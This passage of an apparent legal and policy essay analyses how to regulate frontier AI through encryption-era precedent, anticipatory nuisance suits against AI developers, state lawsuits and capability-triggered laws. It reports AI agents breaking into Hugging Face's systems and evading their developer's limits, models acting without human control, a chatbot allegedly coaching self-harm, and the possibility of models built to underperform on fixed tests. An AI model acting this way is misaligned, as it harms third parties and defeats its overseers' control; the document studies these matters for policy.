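These particular rules failed because they did not limit officials' discretion. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline stopped running if they referred the case to the president, and no court could review the decision. The government had argued that publishing the hydrogen-bomb article would cause immediate disaster, but it did not make that argument here.

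Judge Nelson dissented. He thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and that most people who wanted it had no interest in the ideas it expressed. Judge Bright, who voted with the majority, admitted that this view had some validity.

The panel said that much software is surely not expressive, though people now often cite the case for the proposition that code is speech. The panel also left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Model weights look much more like object code than like Snuffle's source code, which filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing part. A frontier model's weights work as soon as someone loads them, and even specialists can't read them as an explanation of anything. A researcher might still have a good claim to publish the code and papers that describe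 how to train a model.

The decision did not last either. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew its opinion in September 1999. The government then loosened the rules again, and the court sent the case back without a ruling. In 2003 the trial judge found that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue because the new rules did not injure him enough. The withdrawn opinion is therefore not binding precedent. However, in 2000 another federal appeals court held, in a case brought by law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code. That ruling binds federal trial courts in four states.

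In *Privacy's Defenders Podcast*, Richman (2026), who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), credits Bernstein, his lawyer and the EFF, then a young digital rights group, with freeing encryption. The lawsuit probably helped, but the administration had started to retreat in 1996, under pressure from software companies that were losing sales. The withdrawn opinion is still useful to legislators who worry about a First Amendment challenge to an AI licence, because deadlines, clear criteria and an appeal to a judge would address most of the panel's objections.

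### Did the feared harm appear?

A State Department official justified the export rules to the court by saying that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages. If nothing of the kind happened, officials raised a false alarm, and legislators should discount similar warnings about AI. If it did happen, society accepted the harm for the sake of something more valuable.

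Some of it happened. In 2016 the FBI could not open an iPhone that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino shooters. It went to court to make Apple help, then bought another way in. Criminals have also used strong encryption to lock victims' files and demand money for the key, as the WannaCry attack did to British hospitals in 2017. This use was not central to the 1990s debate, and export rules would hardly have stopped it, since the methods had been in print for years.

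But investigators also gained new sources, such as phone location records and messages saved in online backups. An article excerpted on Schneier on Security (2026) argues that a "golden age of surveillance" continues despite encryption, and that governments' new requests to restrict encryption deserve great scepticism. Nobody can count the plots that police missed because they could not read a message, or the thefts that encryption prevented. The fairest reading is that encryption did moderate harm and that Congress, which never required keys for the police, chose to accept it.

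The benefits are easy to exaggerate too. Kehl and colleagues, who wrote to oppose new restrictions, say that strong encryption laid the groundwork for online banking and much else. They also cite the Economic Strategy Institute's 1998 forecast that the export rules would cost the economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The institute had joined civil liberties groups in a brief in Bernstein's case. Even Bernstein, on his cr.yp.to blog (2024), questions crediting Amazon's growth to the 1999 change, when customers may simply have liked a convenient shop with fast delivery. Amazon had been selling to Americans, who could already use strong encryption, since 1995.

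The rules also did damage after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short export keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. Any early technical rule risks leaving similar weaknesses behind.

A society's willingness to accept some lost wiretaps is a poor guide to whether it should accept the harm that a model with a dangerous capability might do. Police lose wiretaps repeatedly but can partly make up for them in other ways, whereas nobody could make up for thousands of deaths. And encryption mostly protects the person who uses it. The NSA announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The US government once held back strong encryption, but it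 now urges everyone to adopt stronger encryption because of what AI can do to the old kind.

### Why the controls failed

The think tank CEPA argues against export controls on AI chips by citing past US controls on encryption and satellites. It says that in both cases the United States gave up a chance to lead the world market without weakening its opponents, and foreign firms advertised their products as free of American rules.

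Export controls on encryption probably failed because other people could make it, rather than because it is software. *Export Control*, a history of the rules, notes that the United States accounted for a little more than half of the world's economy just after the Second World War, which gave its export controls force. By the 1990s, a competent programmer in any country could write good encryption from a published paper. Nobody can write a frontier model that way, because training one takes a vast amount of computing. Published weights are much closer to the encryption case, because nobody can recall them.

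A closed model is easier to control than PGP was, because its developer can switch it off and no one could have switched off PGP. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic could not reliably tell who was foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Hoefer also says the debates of the 1990s settled that the government *can* control the export of intangible code, which is nearly the opposite of the legal lesson that privacy groups draw from them. Both lessons have some truth, because the government kept its legal power over code even though the code had already spread.

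### One history for both sides

Other technologies can be used as precedents in the same two ways. The table lists common inferences from four of them and the test each inference most clearly fails.

| Past technology | What advocates of early rules infer | Test it fails | What opponents infer | Test it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The state should license dangerous models before anyone runs them | Difference: engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave, but not how a model will | Licensing strangles useful industries | Cause: demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities expected |
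| Encryption | Export law reaches software, so it can keep models from rivals | Cause: the law reached encryption, which spread anyway | Controls on software are futile | Difference: nobody can rebuild a closed frontier model from a published paper |
| Medicines | No company should release a model without an agency's approval | Difference: a trial tests a drug for a few stated uses, but a general model has countless uses | Approval keeps useful products from people for years | Stage: the 1938 law gave the agency only 60 days to object |
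| Genetic engineering | Early precautions let a risky science grow safely | Cause: nobody knows whether the precautions prevented any accident | Fears about new technology prove exaggerated | Selection: the chemists who warned about CFCs in the same years were right |

Some of these inferences have better evidence than a table can show. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter drug law of 1962 had cut the number of new medicines by more than half. If he was roughly right, patients went without useful drugs. But that is an argument against the 1962 law, and a legislator could answer it by giving an AI agency a short deadline, as Congress gave the drug regulator in 1938.

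When these arguments fail, it is mostly because they claim too much. A narrower lesson from encryption holds up much better: an export rule loses its force once foreigners can supply an equal product. This lesson explains why the rule stops working, CEPA's satellite example supports it, and it applies to AI however advanced foreign and free models are. A legislator applying it would want to know how many months behind those models are before deciding what an export rule could achieve.

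## Court orders against harm that has not yet happened

Comparing AI to reactors or encryption may persuade a legislator, but stopping a company takes legal authority, such as a court order. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to bar five AI developers from building anything more capable than their current best systems. They do not claim that the catastrophe they fear has already happened. American courts have issued orders against future harm for well over a century, and some decisions from between 1975 and 1981 show how much proof they expect.

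### A landfill above a coal mine

A private nuisance is an activity that unreasonably interferes with someone's use of their land. A public nuisance interferes with something everyone shares, such as clean water. Most people sue after the harm has begun, for example once smoke or a smell has reached them. In a claim of anticipatory nuisance, the plaintiff asks the court to stop the activity before it causes harm.

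The Illinois Supreme Court decided a leading case of this kind, *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services*, in 1981. SCA ran a landfill for toxic chemicals, partly inside a village of about 700 people, with permits from the state's environmental agency. The site lay above an abandoned coal mine. Expert witnesses for the village testified that the ground would sink as the mine collapsed, cracking the clay that was supposed to hold the chemicals in. They also warned that chemicals leaking from different drums might mix and explode. SCA's experts disagreed. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to close the site and dig up and remove the waste.

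The Supreme Court upheld the order even though SCA had permits for the site. It held that a court may stop an activity when it is highly probable that the activity will cause a nuisance. If the harm is only possible, the neighbours must wait and sue afterwards. The judges thought the village had met this standard, and wrote that a court "does not have to wait for it to happen". Dust and fumes from the landfill were already bothering people, which probably helped the village because the judges did not have to rely on forecasts alone.

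Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought the standard too rigid. He would have required a lower probability of harm when the harm would be severe, and a higher one when it would be mild. This difference matters greatly for a danger like the one the nonprofits describe. Suppose one plant has a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone in a town, and another is almost certain to pollute a stream. Under the majority's rule, a court could close the second plant but not the first. Ryan's rule would let it close both. But no other justice joined his opinion, and no Illinois decision binds a judge in California.

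### What a statute can add

A legislature can authorise action on weaker proof. In the early 1970s the Reserve Mining Company was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior. Fibres in the waste resembled asbestos and reached the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. Breathing asbestos causes cancer, but nobody knew whether drinking it did, and a study of tissue from dead Duluth residents had found virtually no such fibres.

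The federal government sued under a water pollution law that covered discharges "endangering" people's health. In 1975 a federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, said it could not find that harm was more likely than not. It held that the law required only a reasonable medical concern, which could rest on an "acceptable but unproved" medical theory. The company therefore had to stop dumping its waste in the water. But because the danger was so uncertain, the court refused to close the plant at once, which would have put about 3,000 people out of work. It gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste onto land, and the dumping ended in 1980.

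In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged a rule that reduced the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove that lead from cars had actually harmed people. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, 5–4. The majority held that "endanger" means a significant risk of harm, which can be either a small chance of great harm or a large chance of small harm. This is close to Justice Ryan's view. The agency did not have to prove each step from exhaust pipe to illness if it had reasonable grounds for its conclusion.

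In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a rule on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no level was safe and did not work out how many workers the old limit endangered. In the lead opinion, Justice Stevens wrote that the agency first had to show that the existing level more likely than not posed a significant risk.

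The agency had to show that there was probably a risk big enough to matter, not that a worker would probably get leukaemia. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be too small, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be big enough. The agency calculated the risk and reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987.

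These three decisions help the nonprofits less than they seem to. In each, Congress had directed officials or judges by law to act on a danger, but it has passed no such law for frontier models. The EPA also needed only to be reasonable, since judges defer to an agency on scientific questions. The nonprofits have no agency on their side and must persuade the judge themselves.

### What the nonprofits allege

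On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* against Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX Super Intelligence companies. The plaintiffs allege that these developers are building systems they neither understand nor control, and have "no realistic plan" to prevent the harm. No court has accepted these allegations.

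California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Under the "unlawful" category, a plaintiff can sue over a violation of another law. In 1998, the California Supreme Court let a group sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal law on such sales gave private citizens no right to sue. The "unfair" category can also cover practices that no other law forbids, but courts disagree about which ones. In disputes between competitors, they require a link to a policy that the legislature has declared.

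The nonprofits point to three such policies. According to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, they are the safe development of frontier AI, the prevention of public nuisances and the protection of computer systems from unauthorised access. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

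- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated rounds;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

The hacking allegation has the clearest basis in existing law, since breaking into computers is already an offence. No California statute forbids developing a superintelligence, so the claim against developing one has to rest on nuisance or on the looser idea of unfairness.

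EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two orders the plaintiffs want. One would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the most capable one it had on the day the suit was filed. The other would bar the use of AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. The Unfair Competition Law helps the plaintiffs because it lets a judge restrain anyone who "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice. A private plaintiff cannot win damages under it, so the dispute is about what the companies do next.

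Bot Mutiny found no response from any defendant and no ruling by 13 November. Meta declined to comment. The companies' likely defences therefore have to be inferred from the law and their statements elsewhere.

### The executives' own warnings

Much of the complaint consists of statements by the companies' leaders. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Elon Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction". A Google DeepMind paper said that AI matching or exceeding people at most mental tasks could plausibly arrive by 2030, and could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta acknowledged only "safety concerns". The plaintiffs also cite Anthropic's warning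 to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Courts normally exclude statements made outside the courtroom, but they make an exception when an opponent uses a party's own statements against it. The exception usually covers what a chief executive says on the company's behalf, so Amodei's estimate can probably be used against Anthropic. It would be harder to use against Meta, whose executives did not make it. Altman's remark would be hard to use against OpenAI because he made it some months before the company existed and could not have been speaking for it.

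These statements are better evidence that a company knew of a risk than that the risk is real, but knowledge matters in a nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they, or firms they had taken over, had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it poisoned children. An AI company whose chief executive had publicly warned of a danger would struggle to argue that it did not know about it.

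The statements are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Amodei did not calculate his 25 per cent from accident records, because there are none. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions an Anthropic employee who put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at 10 per cent. The two estimates describe different outcomes, and neither is a measurement. An executive may also exaggerate a danger to make the product sound powerful, or play it down to reassure customers.

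If litigants use executives' candid statements against them in court, executives may learn to keep quiet, just as engineers have learned from lawsuits to be careful in emails. California requires developers to publish some of what they know about catastrophic risk, but no law requires chief executives to tell interviewers what they privately expect.

### Whether these plaintiffs can sue

Hugging Face could show that OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems. The nonprofits were not the target of any of the attacks they describe, so they must show a different injury. In 2004, voters tightened the Unfair Competition Law to stop lawyers from suing small businesses over trivial violations. Since then, a private plaintiff can sue only if it has lost money or property because of the practice it challenges.

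A 2023 California Supreme Court decision gives organizations a way to sue. The California Medical Association had sued the insurer Aetna for allegedly punishing doctors who referred patients outside its network. The court held that the time the association's staff spent helping doctors respond could count as a loss, because the association had diverted them from other work to counter the practice, and not simply to prepare a lawsuit.

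EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable also says it shifted resources from other work to deal with AI risks. The defendants can reply that a group campaigning for a halt to frontier AI diverts nothing by spending money on that campaign. Much will depend on what Irreplaceable was doing before. Public Citizen, which has worked on many other subjects for decades, might find it easier to prove a diversion if it pleaded one. The requirement seems possible to meet, and one plaintiff who meets it is normally enough to keep a case going.

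The statute that stops developers from blaming an AI's autonomy may help the nonprofits less than they hope. It concerns harm that the AI caused to the plaintiff, and the nonprofits' own loss is staff time, not damage from a hacked server.

### How likely, and how soon

If the judge adopted the rule from *Wilsonville*, Amodei's estimate would defeat the claim it was meant to support, because a 25 per cent chance is not "highly probable". Under Justice Ryan's approach, or the one in *Ethyl*, the same figure would be alarming because the harm might include everyone's death. It is 250 times the one-in-a-thousand risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might find significant, but Stevens was describing a risk that scientists could estimate from studies of exposed people.

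California's cases lean towards the stricter view. In 1994 an appeals court rejected a nuisance claim by property owners near an Orange County airport who feared that its fuel tanks might explode. It held that fear of a future injury was not enough for a private nuisance. California law still leaves some room for Ryan's idea, because when a judge decides whether to issue a temporary order before trial, a strong showing of potential harm can make up for a weaker legal case, though not for a hopeless one.

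Another problem with the 25 per cent figure is that it covers the whole future of AI, whoever builds it, while the order would affect only five developers. Suppose, for illustration, that freezing them would reduce the chance of disaster from 25 per cent to 24. The judge should then weigh the one-point reduction against the harm the freeze would do. That reduction could still be very valuable, since one per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people. But the plaintiffs would need evidence that the freeze would achieve it, and no executive has supplied any.

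The plaintiffs have a stronger case for an order against smaller harms than for one against extinction. AI agents have repeatedly entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI has admitted that its agents did so at Hugging Face. A judge could find it highly probable that this will happen again if nothing changes. The plaintiffs' counsel, Matthew Platkin, wants the court to act on the larger danger too, before the risks "cause devastating and irreversible harm", as Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* quotes him. The break-ins show that developers sometimes lose control of agents, but extinction would require several further steps, and the plaintiffs have to show that each is plausible.

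In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) argues that the plaintiffs mistake a developer's incomplete understanding of its model for an inability to control it. People cannot fully predict aircraft or medicines either, but they test them, limit their use and watch for problems. This is a fair objection to the claim that opaque systems are uncontrollable by nature, but it is a weaker answer to the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI's agents got around the limits it had set.

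### Who would have caused it

A landfill can leak into neighboring wells without anyone else's involvement, but a catastrophe from a frontier model may involve a terrorist who uses it, a thief who copies it or a rival that would have built the same thing a few months later. The lead paint decision suggests that a California court can deal with harm that has several causes. The companies did not escape liability by pointing to the landlords who had let the paint decay, because they only had to be a substantial factor in the harm. But the lead in that case was already on the walls, so the court did not have to guess who would put it there.

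The case against each defendant also differs. The incidents in the opening pages of the complaint all involve OpenAI or Anthropic. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs add that "several" developers were investigating thousands of other cases in which models acted without human control. To restrain Google, Meta or SpaceX for hacking, a judge would need proof that that company's own agents had done it or were about to.

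For an order against future harm, causation also includes whether the order would prevent that harm. A freeze would not bind foreign developers, or American ones that the plaintiffs did not sue. If those developers would reach the same capability soon afterwards, the freeze would only delay it. The plaintiffs can answer that the five defendants are ahead of nearly everyone else, so even a delay would give legislators time to act.

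The order the plaintiffs want would also not stop the conduct they can most easily prove. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI already had, and an order against more capable systems would leave those models running. The order might even permit OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had shelved before the suit, if Astra counts as its most capable system on the day of filing.

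### Could a judge define and supervise the order?

An order has to state clearly what a company may not do, because a judge can fine or jail people for disobeying it. A ban on "more capable" models would not be clear, since a new model might write better code than its predecessor but do worse at chemistry. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the older one in Britain's tests, but over so few attempts that the difference could be luck, so it is unclear whether such a ban would have made the newer one illegal. Even training meant to make a model safer may improve its scores, and so might giving an unchanged model better tools.

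If the parties agreed on a fixed set of tests and a margin of error, developers would have a reason to build models that performed poorly on those tests and well on everything else. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but computing power is only a rough guide to capability.

The second order is similarly difficult to apply because much real work falls between two clear cases. An engineer who asks a model to write one function is plainly directing the work, while a model that chooses the experiment, runs it and reports the result is conducting research by itself. In between, an engineer could approve a hundred of the model's proposals in an afternoon without reading them. A judge could require a named person to approve each training run. Compliance would be simple to verify, but the person could still approve runs without paying attention.

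Judges have issued technical orders before. When the US government settled its antitrust case against Microsoft, the court's final judgment created a committee of three software experts, who had access to the company's source code and monitored the company for years. A similar panel could inspect an AI developer, but the court would then be acting as a small regulator whose rules applied only to companies that had been sued.

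Money is a further obstacle if the nonprofits want a freeze before trial. California requires a plaintiff who obtains such an order to post a bond, from which the defendants can recover their losses if the judge later decides the order was wrong. Companies that spend billions on new models could lose more from a freeze than four charities could guarantee.

A court could issue a much narrower order than the freeze the plaintiffs want. A judge might forbid a company from running agents in hacking tests on any machine that can reach the public internet, or require it to tell victims of a break-in within a fixed number of days. An inspector could check compliance with either rule. Such an order would fit the evidence of past intrusions and would resemble the one in the Reserve Mining case, which changed how the company operated without closing it.

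### Court or legislature?

The companies will almost certainly argue that a freeze is a decision for elected representatives, and they have some good support for that argument. California's legislature considered frontier AI and chose in SB 53 to require disclosure rather than permission. It left the state attorney general to enforce the act's penalties. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court may not condemn conduct that the legislature has expressly allowed. California judges have also declined to hear some claims under this law that would have drawn them into complicated economic policy, such as how to finance health care.

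Other courts have been reluctant to extend nuisance law. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let states use federal nuisance law to limit power companies' greenhouse gas emissions, because Congress had given that job to the EPA. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers and said judges should leave such problems to the legislature.

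None of this is conclusive. A legislature does not approve something by failing to ban it, and SB 53 does not authorize anyone to deploy an agent that hacks. The reasoning of the 2011 decision applies poorly because no federal agency is responsible for regulating frontier models. The Illinois landfill had permits, which no AI developer has. Courts have applied nuisance law to new industries since before there were regulators. In the plaintiffs' press release, carried by Orlando Advocate as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen says the suit asks the court to "apply existing law".

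But that defence is stronger for part of the case than for the whole. Stopping a company from breaking into other people's computers is ordinary work for a judge, but barring every large American developer from improving its best model would require weighing possible deaths against lost medicines, and safety against competition with China, on behalf of people who are not in the courtroom. Hetzscholdt finds the plaintiffs' evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks the freeze is much harder to justify. The court seems most likely to dismiss the case or issue a narrow order, though such a loosely worded statute gives a judge more freedom than the companies would like.

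### Florida and the eight states

State governments avoid some of these difficulties. On 1 June Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they hid ChatGPT's dangers from the public and marketed it to children. He relies on the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices statute, along with common-law claims. The statute lets the state seek an order on the public's behalf, so Uthmeier does not have to show that his office lost money.

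OpenAI at first tried to have a federal court hear the case. In July, Florida called the company's arguments for this "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026). The case was evidently back in the state court in Highlands County by 28 September, when Uthmeier asked a judge there for a temporary order. The order would stop OpenAI from developing any model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (WLRN, 2026). It would also keep ChatGPT from minors in Florida and restrict what OpenAI says about the product.

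This request is easier to administer than the nonprofits' freeze, because someone else would approve the models and the judge would not have to rank them by capability. But the judge would still have to decide who approves them and by what standard. In practice the order would impose a licensing requirement on one company, without the statute that normally defines what a licensing body may demand.

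The remedy is also only loosely connected to the wrong. If OpenAI misled parents, a judge can order it to tell the truth or to keep children off the service. It is harder to see why a deceptive advertisement should let Florida control the training of every future model, including models that OpenAI might never sell there. Uthmeier tries to connect the two by citing the Hugging Face breach and Altman's own calls for the industry to slow down. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes him describing his motion as a rare one that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed".

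That argument exaggerates what Altman agreed to. Someone who wants every company to slow down has not agreed to stop alone while competitors continue. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", and that it had already paused training its most capable models. The pause makes an emergency order look less urgent, but courts are usually reluctant to treat a problem as solved just because a defendant has stopped voluntarily, since it could start again once the case ends.

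In October eight states sued OpenAI in courts across the country. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports their allegation that ChatGPT coached users, some of them teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties for that alleged harm. To prevent future harm, they also want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. There is no accepted test for that, so OpenAI could not tell when it had complied, and the order would amount to a ban. A judge could more easily require specified safeguards for teenagers who talk about suicide, and the alleged injuries support that kind of order most directly.

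In a separate suit, according to Bot Mutiny, other plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to *slow* AI development. Competitors who agree to produce less can break antitrust law even if their motive is safety. A court order to slow down would protect the companies from that charge, because each would be obeying a judge instead of making a deal with its rivals.

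Florida's motion was still pending on 12 November, Hindustan Times reports, more than six weeks after Uthmeier had asked for urgent action.

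## Rules triggered by capability

A judge who freezes a company's models has to work out which of them are too capable, who should test them and what happens to one that fails. A legislature can settle these questions in advance for every developer. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier models, but only the EU law lets a public authority take a model off the market.

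### Choosing whom to cover

Legislators want to cover dangerous models, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. Most of these laws therefore start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a developer can estimate beforehand. The usual estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's of 10²⁶. With twice as much data, the model would exceed California's threshold too.

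Training compute is fairly easy to check, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for months and generates bills. But it is a poor proxy for danger. A small model trained only on biological data could be more useful to someone making a poison than a much larger model trained on novels. A finished model can also do more when its user gives it longer to work, as Britain's AI Security Institute found in its cyber tests, even though the compute used to train the model stays the same.

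Fixed numbers also go out of date. When EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ in 2023, hardly any model had reached it. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on the conservative American blog Hot Air, puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The European Commission can change the EU's figure itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

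Some laws also set a revenue threshold, which exempts small companies. Revenue has even less to do with danger than compute does, because a well-funded laboratory can train a very large model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars without a product. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would deal with this case. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

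What a model can do is the most direct measure of its danger. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for national rules based on capability, including mandatory evaluations before a model is deployed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Anthropic's framework would also eventually move from compute to capability. Such a rule needs tests that everyone accepts, and it can apply only once a model exists. A law probably needs to use compute to decide who must run the tests, and the test results to decide who has further duties.

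### Testing a model and stopping it

Tests can miss abilities. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack once in every hundred attempts. A tester who lets it try 20 times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing only failures, while a criminal who lets it try 500 times has a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one success. Users may also find better instructions than the testers did, or give the model better tools. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore good evidence that a model is dangerous, but a test that finds none is much weaker evidence that it is safe. A law can allow for this by requiring new tests after release and by treating a model as having an ability if its developer cannot rule it out. OpenAI took that approach with Astra in August.

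Someone also has to check the tests. The company knows its model best but has the most to lose from a bad result. An auditor hired by the company depends on the company for its fee. Government testers avoid both problems, but they need access to the model and must hire experts whom the companies could pay several times as much.

If a model fails, the state might be able to stop its release, its use inside the company, or the training of its successor. A power to stop releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model. A power to stop training reaches further, but the state has to rely on forecasts or on tests of a half-trained model to use it. Most of the laws passed so far avoid the problem by giving the state none of these powers.

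### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, would have regulated every stage. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the weights and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

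Independent auditors would have checked developers every year from 2026. The state attorney general could have sought a court order against a developer that broke the rules and, for the most serious violations, a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat. If the compute cost $200 million, a first penalty could have reached $20 million.

OpenAI opposed the bill and said the federal government should set such rules. After legislators adopted some of its amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most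 basic functions of a large system, regardless of how people would use it. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do.

Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide, but that is a reason to cover more models, and his veto left California covering none. The known break-ins of 2026 also involved large developers, the kind of company he thought the bill singled out. This is only weak evidence against him, since large developers are watched more closely and a small one might never have noticed such a breach. His complaint that the bill ignored how a model is used fits a chatbot that drafts letters better than an agent that attacks another company during a test, when no customer is using it.

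### The laws that passed

SB 53, enacted a year later, dropped the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the audits. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties and must follow the safety frameworks they publish. Critical safety incidents must be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

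New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 adds the yearly audit that California had dropped.

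The EU AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". A developer may argue that its model does not, and the Commission may designate a model trained with less compute if it poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself, and requiring developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. But the duties mainly concern models on the European market, so a model that a company keeps for its own research may fall outside them.

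| Law | Trigger | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety plan, shutdown ability, no release at unreasonable risk | Independent auditor, yearly | 10% of cost of training compute; 30% for a repeat | Yes, through a court |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | The company; the state can sue | $1 million per violation | No |
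| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, with 72-hour reports | The company; a new state office | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat | No |
| SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Much as in SB 53, plus an audit | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat | No |
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; Commission can add models | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | The company; the Commission can evaluate | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

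The penalties differ more than the duties do. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 3 per cent of revenue, while a $1 million fine in California would be 0.002 per cent. The American fines are too small to deter such a company by themselves, but a public finding that it broke its own safety framework might hurt it more.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest American bills failed, while modest ones that match what the industry already does became law. The state laws therefore mostly keep careful companies from lowering their standards, or make careless ones produce the same documents as their rivals.

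### California's first year

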